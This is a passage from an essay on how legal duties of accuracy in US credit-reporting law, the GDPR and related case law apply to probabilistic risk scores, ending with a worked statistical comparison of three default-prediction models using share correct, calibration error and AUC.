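# What a legal duty of accuracy means for probabilistic predictions about individuals

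## Legal duties of accuracy, and how a prediction differs from a record

Many legal systems require organisations that hold information about people to keep it accurate. An accuracy duty is any legal rule that requires information about a person, or a system that produces it, to be accurate. The best-known accuracy duty in the United States applies to credit bureaus and background-check companies, while one in Europe applies to nearly every organisation that processes personal data. Canada's federal prison service must take reasonable steps to keep its information on prisoners accurate, and the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy.

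Many of these organisations now also produce, buy or use scores for how likely a person is to default on a loan, commit another crime or do well in a job. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, call such scores "guesses about individuals' likely actions and risks". These guesses differ in kind from records, and the legislators who wrote the older duties mostly had records in mind.

### Secret files

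American consumers owed less than $6 billion in 1945 and more than $116 billion in 1969. Lenders who no longer knew their customers bought reports on them from credit bureaus, which by the late 1960s kept files on more than 110 million people and issued over 97 million reports in a single year. *The Fair Credit Reporting Act*, a 1971 note in the Duke Law Journal, reproduces these figures from a Senate committee. The files held payment histories and court records, but some also described a person's habits and morals, based on what investigators heard from neighbours and co-workers. In *How the Fair Credit Reporting Act Regulates Big Data*, Hoofnagle lists sexual orientation, drinking, unmarried cohabitation and rumours of trouble with the police among the contents, and adds that investigators sometimes made up derogatory material.

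A person could lose a loan, an insurance policy or a job over such a file and never learn that it existed. The Senate committee complained that people had no way of knowing a report had harmed them, no way of seeing the file if they did find out, and great difficulty correcting errors if they did see it. Because the bureaus' customers were lenders, insurers and employers, a bureau lost no business by treating the people in its files badly.

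In a July 1971 newspaper report, *U.S. moves to curb prying*, Beattie divided the contents of the files into "hard data" (income, career, bills) and "soft data" (gossip). Clerical errors in the hard data were common and easy to fix. Beattie quoted the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who thought soft data were inherently impossible to check because they rested on opinion and hearsay. Beattie's example was a report by the Retail Credit Company, the largest firm in the business, that led an insurer to refuse two women a policy. The investigator had reported "lesbian activities" on the word of neighbours, none of whom claimed to have seen any.

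### Two duties in their own words

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) in October 1970. Its first finding, in the section titled *Congressional findings and statement of purpose*, is that inaccurate credit reports impair the efficiency of the banking system, so the Act was meant to serve lenders as well as the people the reports describe. Under 15 U.S.C. 1681e(b) (*Compliance procedures*), an agency that prepares a consumer report must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" in what it reports about the person.

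The duty of accuracy in 1681e(b) binds consumer reporting agencies, which are businesses that regularly assemble or evaluate information on consumers in order to supply reports to third parties. These include credit bureaus and companies that screen tenants or job applicants for others. The duty does not bind the banks and landlords who read the reports, or the creditors who supply the raw entries. According to Hynes (2017), in *"Maximum Possible Accuracy" in Credit Reports*, those creditors face almost no liability for misstatements. In return for their new obligations, the agencies received broad protection from defamation suits.

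*The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) traces the American and European traditions of data protection to the fair information practices that American officials set out in the 1970s. The United States applied these principles seriously to its own government and, in the private sector, only to credit reporting. European countries applied them to all processing of personal data. The EU harmonised their laws in a 1995 directive and then in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which became enforceable in May 2018. Britain has kept its own version of the GDPR.

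Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". It also requires "every reasonable step" to erase or correct data that are inaccurate, "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". The duty falls on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data, such as a bank, a hospital, a landlord or a ministry.

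Under the duty of accuracy, the same entry can be accurate for one purpose and inaccurate for another. *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on its Deldits judgment, describes a refugee in Hungary whom the asylum authority registered as female despite medical certificates giving a male gender identity. The authority refused to change the entry without proof of surgery. The Court held that Hungary could not demand such proof, and that the accuracy of the entry depended on why the authority had collected it. If the purpose was to identify the person, the entry would appear to refer to the gender in which the person lives, not the one assigned at birth, though the Court left the Hungarian court to verify this.

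### Being right and taking care

American law requires an agency to take reasonable steps to be accurate, not to be right every time, so the agency is liable for a false entry only when it was careless.

The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit applied it in June 2026 in *Fraase v. Advantage Credit Bureau*. Austin Fraase applied for a job with a parks department, which ordered a background check. The report listed a speeding conviction that belonged to his twin brother Aaron. Nobody disputed that the entry was false. But the reporting agency's employees had searched the state courts' website under the right name and date of birth, and the website grouped the twins in one "case jacket" that listed Austin as an alias for Aaron. The court ruled against Fraase, finding that the agency could reasonably rely on an official source unless it had notice of systemic problems with that source.

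*Millstone v. O'Hanlon Reports, Inc.* (1974) is an older example of carelessness. James Millstone, a newspaper editor, bought car insurance after moving from Washington to St. Louis in 1971. The insurer said it would cancel his policy because of a report that neighbours disliked him, thought him a "hippy type" and suspected him of using drugs. It relented a day later, after his agent vouched for him. O'Hanlon's investigator had gathered all of the accusations from one neighbour in under half an hour, but wrote that several sources agreed. He typically produced 140 to 160 reports every two weeks, and nobody checked the accusations with a second source, though O'Hanlon's manual called for it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri found a wilful breach and awarded $2,500 in actual damages and $25,000 in punitive damages.

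Under a duty of care, records can contain many errors without anyone having broken the law. Hynes cites a Federal Trade Commission estimate that 21% of credit reports contained a material error, meaning an item that changed after the consumer challenged it. About 5% had errors that could affect the terms of a car loan.

The legal test for correction differs from the test for compensation. Under the FCRA, a consumer can dispute an item, and the agency must delete it if it is inaccurate or the agency cannot verify it, however careful the agency was. Article 16 of the GDPR likewise gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them rectified without undue delay. A complaint about accuracy can therefore raise both whether the organisation took enough care and whether the item is wrong. A court can assess the care that went into a scoring model fairly easily by examining the data and the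 testing. It is much less clear what it would mean for one person's score to be wrong, as comparing a score with an ordinary entry shows.

### A record and a prediction

Take two statements that a landlord might read about the same applicant: "missed the March payment" and "50% likely to default within a year". The first is a record, a statement of a past or present fact about a person that somebody can check against a source. The second is a prediction, a statement about something not yet known about a person, inferred from data on that person and on others. (Predictions in this sense need not concern the future. An estimate that an applicant has probably overstated her income is one too.)

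The record shows whether one event happened on one account, while the prediction gives the likelihood of an event that may never happen.

Different evidence would show a record and a prediction to be wrong. A bank statement showing a payment on 3 March refutes the record of a missed payment. No single fact refutes a predicted 50% chance of default, because the prediction allows for both default and repayment. One outcome can contradict only a prediction of 0% or 100%. Evidence against a 50% prediction has to come from the outcomes of many people who received it. If far fewer than half of them default, the prediction was probably too high. Statisticians call this comparison calibration and have several measures of it, all of which judge a set of predictions together.

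A record is right or wrong on the day the agency enters it, and the FCRA gives an agency thirty days to investigate a dispute. But the outcome that bears on a prediction arrives only after somebody has acted on it, and sometimes never arrives, since a landlord who turns an applicant away does not find out whether she would have paid. A score can also help cause what it predicts. Citron and Pasquale point out that marking somebody as a bad risk raises that person's cost of borrowing, which makes insolvency more likely. Hoofnagle credits the rule that agencies must delete what they cannot verify with removing the old gossip from credit files. Applied literally, that rule would remove predictions too, because nobody can verify them on the day of the dispute.

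The missed payment comes from the applicant's own account, but the 50% prediction comes partly from her account and partly from what happened to other people with similar histories. She could correct every line about herself without changing how the calculation turns those lines into a number. She cannot inspect that part of the calculation either. Citron and Pasquale note that the FCRA lets people dispute items in their credit history but does not require bureaus to reveal how they convert a history into a score.

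Records and predictions are nevertheless connected in practice, because predictions are made from records. Hoofnagle describes the case of Judy Thomas, whose file a credit bureau regularly merged with Judith Upton's. Their Social Security numbers differed by one digit and their first names shared three letters. Any score the bureau computed from the merged file would have been based partly on Upton's records.

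But records without errors do not guarantee good predictions. Hynes observes that a blank credit report contains no misstatements and is useless for telling good risks from bad. The 1970 Act also made agencies drop most adverse items after seven years, true or not, although research that Hynes cites finds that old adverse information helps predict default. He therefore distinguishes between freedom from misstatement and what he calls predictive accuracy, which is how well a report helps its users sort people by risk. Congress never defined "accuracy" in the Act. Hynes thinks that if efficiency were the only goal, courts should read the word in the predictive sense and mostly defer to the industry. He concedes that the Act also calls for reporting that is "fair and equitable", which may justify the current practice of policing misstatements more strictly than omissions. That seems right, but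 it leaves open what fairness requires when the disputed item is itself a prediction.

The Act contains a faint hint that scores differ from other information in a consumer's file. A neighbouring section requires agencies to show consumers everything in their files, but it exempts "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors". The accuracy duty has no such exemption. One could infer that Congress deliberately kept scores under the accuracy duty, or that it never thought of a score as part of the file. The wording alone does not show which inference is right.

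### Ana's 50%

A score is a number that expresses a prediction. It may be a probability, as in the landlord's 50%, or only a rank. The FICO credit score, for example, runs from 300 to 850. A score of 700 ranks its holder above people with 650 and below people with 750, but it does not mean a 70% chance of any outcome.

Suppose a company sells tenant-screening scores to landlords. Its model uses payment histories and court records to estimate each applicant's probability of defaulting on the rent within a year. The company scores 1,000 applicants, all of whom get a flat, so every outcome eventually becomes known, and 200 of them default. The base rate, the share of the whole population for whom the predicted event happens, is then 20%. A company with no model could have given every applicant a 20% probability and been right about the group, but its scores wouldn't have helped landlords choose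 between applicants.

Ana is one of the 1,000 and has a score of 50%. A landlord who sees it will think she is two and a half times as risky as the average applicant.

In the United States, the company would be a consumer reporting agency because it regularly evaluates information on consumers for third parties. If the landlord had calculated the same score from his own records for his own use, the FCRA's accuracy duty would not apply to him. Under the GDPR, he would be a controller either way.

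Several things could be wrong with Ana's 50%. The model may have counted an eviction suit against a different woman with the same name. Or the suit may have been hers, but the landlord withdrew it a week later and the file omits that. Perhaps only three in ten of the applicants who scored 50% defaulted. The company may have built its model on suburban families and never tested it on people who live as Ana does. A rival model with an equally good track record may put her at 20%. Or Ana may pay her rent on time every month. Which of these does a duty of accuracy cover?

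## Whether a prediction can be inaccurate at all

Some German lawyers would tell Ana that she has no complaint about the 50% itself. In their view, a prediction can't be accurate or inaccurate, so an accuracy duty covers only the payment history behind her score.

Their argument is about opinions in general. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion*, attribute it to scholars such as Tobias Herbst and Sebastian Dienst, who both contributed to 2018 handbooks on the GDPR, and set out to refute it. Applied to a score, it goes like this:

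1. Information is accurate if it agrees with the facts.
2. An opinion comes from interpreting facts through some framework, so there is no objective fact for it to agree or disagree with.
3. A prediction about a person is an opinion of this kind.
4. Therefore a prediction cannot be inaccurate.

Reading accuracy as agreement with the facts has good support. European data protection authorities wrote in 2014 that "accurate" generally means accurate as to a matter of fact. According to *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* (Häuselmann and Custers, 2024), Germany's Federal Administrative Court, in a case about a disputed date of birth in a passport, likewise considered data correct if they match reality.

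The claim about opinions is easiest to accept for a statement such as "Titius is a reliable borrower", an example the European authorities once used. Two bankers who read the same file can disagree about Titius because one minds late payments more, and no further document would settle their disagreement.

But a percentage is a different kind of statement from "reliable". Suppose a weather forecaster says there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, and it rains. The rain doesn't refute her forecast, just as one default wouldn't refute a 50% prediction like Ana's. Now suppose she says 30% on a hundred different days and it rains on sixty of them. If 30% had been right every time and the days were independent, the chance of at least sixty rainy days would be less than one in a million. Anyone who thinks opinions cannot be inaccurate has to say that nothing is wrong with her forecasts. Their argument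 assumes that if no single fact can refute a statement, no set of facts can, which is false for probabilities.

Hideyuki Matsumi and Daniel Solove, whom Häuselmann and Custers discuss, reach the same conclusion without mentioning opinions. They hold that unverifiable predictions are not inaccurate, because the event has not yet happened or failed to happen. For them the real issue is whether a prediction is fair and causes no unwarranted harm. Their argument exempts different statements from Herbst's. "Ana will miss the March payment" involves hardly any interpretation, but on their view it is neither true nor false in February, though anyone can check it by April. "Ana was a difficult tenant" is an opinion about the past, so Herbst would exempt it and they would not. Ana's 50% is a problem for both views because even waiting until April doesn't settle whether it was accurate.

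### Value judgments in the German courts

German courts took the distinction between fact and opinion from the law on damaging speech and applied it to credit reporting. Becker (2011), in *Zur Haftung für kreditbeeinträchtigende Bonitätsauskünfte*, discusses a February 2011 judgment by the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court. A businessman wanted a credit agency in the Creditreform group to drop an unfavourable entry about his creditworthiness. He lost because the entry was an evaluation rather than a statement of fact, and the agency had described the underlying facts correctly. In Becker's summary, a credit assessment is a subjective judgment based on facts that anyone can check, and freedom of expression protects it.

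Becker also limits that protection. An agency can be liable if its assessment rests on false facts or departs so glaringly from what others would conclude on comparable facts that it amounts to abuse, and improper motives may count against it. So even here an assessment can be too far from the facts to be lawful. But the limits are very generous, and a careless model that gave Ana 50% where a careful one would give 30% would fall well within them.

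In August 2025 the regional court in Landshut, Bavaria, applied the idea to the GDPR (LG Landshut, *Keine Berichtigung von Score-Werten*, 2025). A man had sued SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. He had settled a telephone debt almost four years after the creditor obtained an enforceable title, and a car loan debt about a year after the lender sent him the final account. SCHUFA kept both entries for three years after he paid, and his score stood at 20.22 out of 100. He did not dispute the debts, but argued that SCHUFA had stored them for too long and that a score calculated from them was therefore inaccurate.

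SCHUFA had deleted both entries by the time of the hearing, so the court took him to be asking for a new score without them. It refused in one sentence, reasoning that scores are value judgments and by their nature cannot be "unrichtig" (incorrect), and cited a 2014 judgment of the Federal Court of Justice. The case then went to the appeal court in Munich.

That sentence is much broader than the 2011 judgment, which protected an evaluation of correctly described facts. Taken literally, the sentence would also protect a score that SCHUFA had calculated from someone else's debts. The Landshut court did not have to decide such a case, because the entries in front of it were correct.

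Not every German court has accepted the defence that a score is an opinion. *Scoring*, by the insurance broker exali, describes a businessman who had always paid his bills on time but learned from a supplier that a credit agency had given him its worst risk rating. The agency pleaded freedom of opinion, but the court rejected that defence for a rating based on unsuitable data. OLG München (2025), the higher regional court in Munich, described a score as the share of payment problems observed among comparable people. If that description is right, a score is hardly a "value judgment", because a share can be counted.

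The Munich lawyer Thomas Helbing, in *Accuracy (Article 5(1)(d) GDPR)*, thinks the accuracy duty covers forecasts and correlations, and that a value judgment can be wrong because of flawed facts, false premises or bad inferences. He treats whether a characteristic actually correlates with people's ability to pay as a question of accuracy.

### Facts plus a framework

Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius accept that a score is an opinion, but they argue that opinions can still be accurate or inaccurate. They define an opinion as an assertion that somebody builds by putting facts through "some interpretative framework to produce new, probable facts", a definition that covers nearly everything an algorithm infers about people. They therefore examine the facts and the framework in turn.

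A duty of accuracy is easier to apply to the facts behind a prediction than to the prediction itself. The duty covers a fact recorded in a file, and it still covers that fact after someone draws a conclusion from it. A diagnosis based on another patient's blood test, for example, is unreliable however well the doctor reasons.

The framework behind an opinion is harder to assess, because no framework gives certainty. They argue that some frameworks are still more reliable than others, and that the law routinely treats them that way. People trust a doctor's diagnosis more than a layman's, and Britain punishes people who pass themselves off as doctors. Negligence law expects doctors to use methods that their profession accepts, so a doctor who diagnosed broken ribs by smell would fall short. They argue that a court can likewise ask whether the framework behind an opinion is "accurate enough"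 for how the opinion is used.

They take the idea of "accurate enough" from the GDPR, which ties accuracy to the purpose for which data are used. A sequenced genome may contain a few errors in every million data points and still reliably identify the person it came from, so it would make no sense to call it inaccurate for that purpose. Where a field has its own standards, as medicine does, they would let those standards inform the GDPR's. Elsewhere the line would depend on context, including the harm errors do to the person and the burden that greater accuracy would place on the organisation.

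They also argue that the duty *should* cover opinions. Its purpose is to protect people from decisions that rest on a false picture of them, and a bank or landlord can turn someone away over a bad opinion as easily as over a false fact. They consider two objections. The first is that the duty would be superfluous, because an insurer that predicts badly loses money and will try to predict well anyway. They reply that a superfluous duty does no harm, and that not every organisation is in the insurer's position. The American credit bureaus of the 1960s, for example, were not. The second objection is that the duty would restrict free speech. The European Court of Human Rights has protected a Polish councillor who publicly accused colleagues of money laundering, and a strict accuracy duty would have silenced him. They reply that the required degree of accuracy varies with the context, and that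 political speech can have a wide margin of error.

Accuracy can be relevant to opinions. Consistent with this, the Supreme Court of Canada held in 2018 that the results of risk assessment tools are "information" that the prison service must take reasonable steps to keep accurate.

This helps Ana less than it seems to. A framework's reliability is judged across many cases. A good doctor using accepted methods still misdiagnoses some patients, and on Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius's account those diagnoses would seem to pass the test along with the correct ones. With ribs this matters little, because an X-ray can show that the doctor was wrong about this patient. No similar check exists for Ana's 50%. Once somebody has checked her records and tested the model on a large group, there is nothing more about her to examine. Likewise, a forecaster with a sound model and a working barometer passes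 the test on the day it rains, while one who reads tea leaves fails it even when she happens to be right.

An "accurate enough" standard also starts to look like a duty of care. A test of whether the company used a decent method is closer to the test American courts apply to an agency's procedures than to a test of whether an entry is true.

### Residence permits and exam scripts

The Court of Justice of the European Union has not decided whether a credit score can be inaccurate. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the Advocate General, an adviser whose opinion does not bind the court, wrote that people could have the data behind a score corrected if those data were wrong. Häuselmann and Custers read this as not covering the score itself. The court decided the case without addressing the question. Two older judgments, both under the 1995 directive, come closest to an answer.

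In *YS* (2014), applicants for residence permits in the Netherlands wanted to see the internal minute in which an official had applied the law to their cases. The court held that the facts about them in the minute were their personal data, but that the legal analysis was not and was not "liable to be the subject of a check of its accuracy" by the applicant. Applicants who thought the reasoning was wrong had to challenge it through an immigration appeal.

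The Advocate General in *YS* argued that a person's weight is a fact, whether stated in kilograms or as "underweight", but that the steps of reasoning from one to the other are not a fact about the person. If that is right, Ana's 50% score looks more like "underweight" than like the reasoning, since it is the result the landlord reads.

In *Nowak* (2017), a man who had taken a professional examination wanted his marked script. This time the court held that personal data include opinions and assessments that relate to the person, and that both his answers and the examiner's comments qualified. It judged accuracy by the purpose of the data, as it later did in the case of the refugee in Hungary. An exam script is meant to show what the candidate knew on the day, and his mistakes help show that, so they are not inaccuracies and he cannot correct them afterwards. The court's examples of inaccuracies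 were another candidate's answers under his name, missing pages, and comments that fail to record what the examiner thought.

The Advocate General in *Nowak* said that an examiner's comment would not be wrong even if its evaluation had no objective justification, because the comment exists to record the examiner's opinion.

Wachter and Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* that these judgments give people some control over what goes into an assessment and almost none over what comes out of it. They call inferences, meaning anything an organisation deduces about a person, "economy class" personal data. They conclude that people cannot rectify an inference under data protection law, even if it is objectively wrong, unless some other procedure exists for contesting it. Failed exam candidates and refused asylum seekers usually have such a procedure, but rejected borrowers often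 do not.

They distinguish inferences that can be checked when they are made from those that can't. A company that has guessed somebody's income can ask her whether the guess is right. It can't check "high-risk borrower" this way because the label is subjective, or "will apply for a mortgage within two years" because that is about the future. For important decisions that rest on uncheckable inferences, they propose a new right that would require the company to justify the inference in advance, partly by showing that its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. Like Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius, they would test the method, but they think the law needs to change first.

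Häuselmann and Custers say that this reading of the cases is wrong. They argue that the court allowed examiners' comments to be challenged for accuracy, and that the limits it set came from the specific circumstances of examinations and legal analyses. They distinguish absolute accuracy, such as whether a date of birth is correct, from relative accuracy, which depends on the purpose, and they hold that only relative accuracy is binding after *Nowak*.

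They seem to be right on the main point, because the purpose test in *Nowak* gives different results for different assessments. An examiner's comment is meant to record the examiner's view, whereas landlords buy tenant scores to find out how likely an applicant is to default, not what the software calculated. Judged by that purpose, a score of 50% is inaccurate if only 30% of the people who receive it default. Courts don't have to accept this extension, and the examples in *Nowak* are all errors of recording, which is the best evidence for the more pessimistic reading. Wachter and Mittelstadt themselves allow that the purpose test could one day apply to the content of inferences, though they doubt it would where someone has asked for the assessment, as a loan applicant does.

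A prediction isn't inaccurate just because it is probabilistic, so Häuselmann and Custers are also wrong to call predictions "likely inaccurate due to their probabilistic nature". If it rains on thirty of the hundred days for which a forecaster said 30%, her forecasts were uncertain but not inaccurate. She would have sounded surer if she had said "no rain" each time, but she would have been less accurate.

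### Two senses of accuracy in Britain

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a middle position. In *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), it uses "accuracy" for the legal principle that personal data must not be "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", and "statistical accuracy" for how often an AI system gives the right answer on test data.

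In the ICO's view, the accuracy principle applies to a system's outputs as well as its inputs. But many outputs are "statistically informed guesses", and an organisation need not get every guess right. Its records should show that the output is a guess, where it came from and which system made it. A prediction recorded as a prediction can therefore satisfy the principle even if it turns out to be wrong.

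The quality of a system's guesses matters mainly under the separate principle of fairness. A system must be "sufficiently statistically accurate" for its purpose, and the organisation must consider what happens to people when the system is wrong. The ICO adds that a system that guesses badly may also break the rule that personal data must be adequate and relevant. In March 2023 it moved this material, unchanged, from its chapter on fairness to a new one on accuracy. It has marked the material as under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025.

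For Ana, this means that a file reading "our model estimates a 50% risk of default" is accurate as long as the model did estimate 50%. If the estimate is poor, she can complain only that the company treated her unfairly. She would then have to rely on remedies other than correction, because the right to have data corrected is part of the duty of accuracy.

The ICO's definition of statistical accuracy also fits probabilities poorly, because it assumes that each guess is right or wrong, and a 30% chance of rain is neither. To score a forecaster this way, someone has to convert her 30% into "no rain", which will be wrong on three such days out of ten even if her percentages are perfect. The ICO does warn that a single overall figure can mislead. If 90% of incoming emails are spam, a filter that labels every message as spam is 90% accurate but useless.

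### Objectively and readily verifiable

American courts set the limits of the duty of accuracy in disputes about debts, and they were concerned more with legal questions than with opinions. In *Denan v. Trans Union* (2020), two borrowers had taken online loans from lenders owned by Native American tribes. They argued that the loans were void under their states' laws, so a credit bureau could not accurately report them as debts. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit ruled for the bureau. It held that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires factual accuracy, and that credit bureaus are not equipped to decide whether a loan is legally valid, which is a job for courts.

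The Second Circuit put the test differently in *Mader v. Experian* (2023). A man claimed that his bankruptcy had wiped out a student loan that still appeared on his credit report. His claim depended on an unsettled question of bankruptcy law. The court held that an item is inaccurate under the Act only if the error is "objectively and readily verifiable", and the error he alleged was not.

Later that year the same court decided *Sessa v. Trans Union*. A woman's credit report showed that she owed a large final payment on a leased car, and she said that the lease imposed no such debt. The trial court had dismissed her claim as a legal dispute. The appeals court revived it and rejected any rule that only factual errors count. The test is whether the agency could objectively and readily verify the information, even if that means reading a contract.

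None of these cases involved a score. Ana's 50% would be hard to classify under the *Denan* test, since it is neither an ordinary fact nor a legal conclusion. The Second Circuit's test is more useful because it depends on what anyone could check. No document states Ana's own chance of defaulting, so a claim that the true figure is 20% fails. But anyone could check the court record in a few minutes to see whether the eviction suit in her file is hers.

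The question whether half of the people with a score of 50% in fact default falls between these. It is objective, because one can count the defaults. It isn't readily verifiable for Ana, who has no access to the other applicants' outcomes, and it wasn't for anybody in the first year, before there were outcomes to count. It should be for a company that has tested its model. The court in *Denan* excused credit bureaus because they were the wrong people to decide whether a loan was valid. That reason doesn't apply to a company that calculates its own scores, because it is about the best placed of anyone to check them.

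A court could still take a narrower view and treat a score as accurate if it is the number the formula produces from correct entries. This would be the American equivalent of treating the examiner's comment in *Nowak* as accurate because it records what the examiner thought. The test would be very easy to apply, and the duty to report accurately would not cover the formula itself.

### Inputs, method and output

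Ana's score has three layers, and any of them can be wrong while the others are in order.

The inputs are the records that go into the calculation. If the company has counted another woman's eviction suit, an input is false, and one can prove that in the ordinary way. If the suit was Ana's but the landlord withdrew it, the input is true but incomplete, which raises the separate problem of statements that mislead by omission. Neither Herbst's argument nor the 2011 German judgment protects false inputs. Only the broadest reading of the Landshut court's wording would protect them once they had been turned into a score.

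The method is what turns the inputs into a number. It includes the data from which the company built its model, the factors it chose and the weight it gave them. A company that built its model on suburban families and never tested it on people who live as Ana does may have a bad method even if every line in her file is right. The lawyers disagree most about whether a bad method is a matter of accuracy. Helbing, like Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius, treats it as one, the ICO treats it mainly as a matter of fairness, and Wachter and Mittelstadt think European law barely covers it.

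The reader sees the stated output, such as "50% likely to default within a year." This gives more information than a rank, so it can be wrong in more ways. The percentages may all be too high even if the inputs are correct and the method separates good payers from bad ones very well. If 30% of the applicants given a 50% risk default, the company could correct the error by reporting 30% instead, without changing anyone's rank. A typing error that turns 15% into 50% also makes the stated output inaccurate.

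A prediction can also be inaccurate if it is recorded without being marked as a prediction. Swiss police once found business cards on a woman and entered her in their records as a prostitute, a case that later went to the European Court of Human Rights. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that if such a record does not show where the label came from, the next agency to read it will take the inference for a fact. Even if the police read the cards correctly and had some reason for their suspicion, the entry still presented as fact something they had only inferred.

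Two of Ana's complaints remain. Paying her rent every month would not reveal an error in any layer, just as one wet day does not reveal an error in a 30% forecast of rain. A rival company may also have the same correct records, a method with an equally good track record, and percentages that match actual default rates equally well, and still put her risk of default at 20%.

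## Calibration, discrimination and overall error

A court needs a measure of accuracy to decide whether the method behind Ana's 50% is accurate enough. Statisticians use several measures, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Neither the FCRA nor the GDPR specifies which one to use.

### Three models

Suppose three models score the 1,000 applicants from Ana's example, 200 of whom default. Model A gives every applicant the base rate, a 20% chance of default. Model B sorts applicants into three groups and gives them 5%, 25% and 50%. Model C uses the same groups but gives them 30%, 60% and 90%.

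| Applicants | Defaulted | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 25 | 20% | 5% | 30% |
| 300 | 75 | 20% | 25% | 60% |
| 200 | 100 | 20% | 50% | 90% |

Ana is one of the 200 people in the last row, so the 50% that her landlord saw is model B's.

In the formulas below, $n$ is the number of people, $p_i$ is a model's predicted probability that person $i$ will default, and $y_i$ is 1 if that person defaults and 0 if not.

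### The share of correct calls

The simplest measure turns every probability into a yes or a no. Somebody picks a cut-off, calls everyone at or above it a defaulter and everyone below it a payer, and counts how often this was right:

$$\text{share correct} = \frac{\text{defaulters called defaulters} + \text{payers called payers}}{n}$$

With a cut-off of 50%, model A classifies nobody as a defaulter, which is correct for the 800 people who paid, or 80%. Model B classifies the 200 people in Ana's group as defaulters, correctly for 100 of them, and the other 800 people as payers, correctly for 700, so it also scores 80%. The models tie on this measure even though a landlord could use model B, but not model A, to choose between applicants.

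The ICO uses "statistical accuracy" to mean the share of correct calls. EDPS (2025), guidance on AI risks from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, uses the term in the same way. The ICO recommends also measuring precision (the share of people called defaulters who do default) and recall (the share of defaulters whom the model catches). Both are 50% for model B. Model A's recall is zero, which shows that it catches no defaulters.

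A further problem is that 50% is seldom a sensible cut-off. Suppose a default costs the landlord three times as much as turning away a good tenant. He should then refuse anyone whose risk is above 25%, and at exactly 25% it makes no difference to him. If he refuses everyone at 25% or more, model B is right about only 65% of applicants, while model A, which still predicts no defaults, is right about 80%. But if each good tenant refused counts as a loss of 1 and each default as a loss of 3, he loses 600 with model A and 400 with model B, so model B is better for his purpose despite its lower share of correct predictions.

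Statisticians call a measure "proper" if, on average, no model can score better than the one that gives the correct probabilities. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reviewed 32 measures and found that the share of correct classifications is improper at most cut-offs that matter in medicine. For women with an ovarian tumour, for example, doctors often recommend more extensive surgery once the risk of cancer reaches 10%. They accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer because missing a cancer is much worse than operating unnecessarily.

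The same thing happens with real loans. Tiwari (*CredWise*, 2026) trained a model on 1.1 million loans that the online lender Lending Club made between 2007 and 2016, then tested it on 56,311 loans from 2018. With a cut-off of 23%, the model classified 65% of the test loans correctly. Since 15.75% of the 2018 loans defaulted, predicting that every borrower would repay would have been correct 84% of the time.

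### Calibration

A model is calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives any particular probability, that share have the event:

$$P(y = 1 \mid p = v) = v \quad \text{for every value } v \text{ that the model gives}$$

Model A is calibrated because it predicted a 20% chance of default for 1,000 people, and 200 of them defaulted. Model B is calibrated because default rates matched its predictions in all three groups, at 5% (25 of 500 people), 25% (75 of 300) and 50% (100 of 200). Model C is not calibrated because only 5% of the people with a predicted 30% chance of default defaulted.

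The usual way to put a number on the failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts people into bins by the probability they received, takes the gap between the average probability and the actual default rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of people in bin $b$, $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of them who defaulted and $\bar{p}_b$ is the average probability they received. The ECE is zero for models A and B. For model C it is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.31, so its percentages are 31 points off on average. An average can hide a large error for a few people, so *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests also looking at the largest gap when errors have serious consequences. The largest gap in model C is 40 points, in Ana's group.

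Calibration helps people plan because, as Höltgen (2026) puts it in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, they can know how many events will occur without knowing which ones. A landlord who accepts all 200 people in Ana's group can use model B to budget for 100 defaults. If he accepts all 1,000 applicants and adds up model C's probabilities, he will expect 510 defaults but get 200.

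Calibrated probabilities are also safe to act on. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, prove that someone who has only a calibrated model's predictions can do no better than to treat them as exactly right. It is not safe to treat model C's predictions that way. Model C gives every applicant a probability of at least 30%, so the landlord with the 25% cut-off would refuse all 1,000 and lose 800 good tenants. That loss is greater than the 600 he loses with model A, which contains no information about any individual.

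But calibration is easy to achieve. Gopalan and Hu point out that a model that always predicts the average is perfectly calibrated, and model A does exactly that. Ana gets 20% from model A and 50% from model B, and neither figure is miscalibrated, because one describes all the applicants and the other describes 200 of them. (Calibration is also a property of the whole population, so a model can have it and still be badly wrong about a small group within it.)

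### Discrimination

Statisticians use "discrimination" for how well scores separate people who have the event from people who do not. The word has nothing to do with unequal treatment here. The standard measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve" after the graph from which people first calculated it. Pick one defaulter and one payer at random. The AUC is the chance that the defaulter has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

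$$\text{AUC} = P(p_{\text{defaulter}} > p_{\text{payer}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(p_{\text{defaulter}} = p_{\text{payer}})$$

In model A every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. Model B has 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs. The 100 defaulters in Ana's group each outrank the 700 payers in the other two groups, which makes 70,000 pairs. The 75 defaulters in the middle group each outrank the 475 payers in the safest group, which adds 35,625. A further 38,750 pairs are ties, and each counts as half. The AUC is therefore (105,625 + 19,375) / 160,000, or 0.78.

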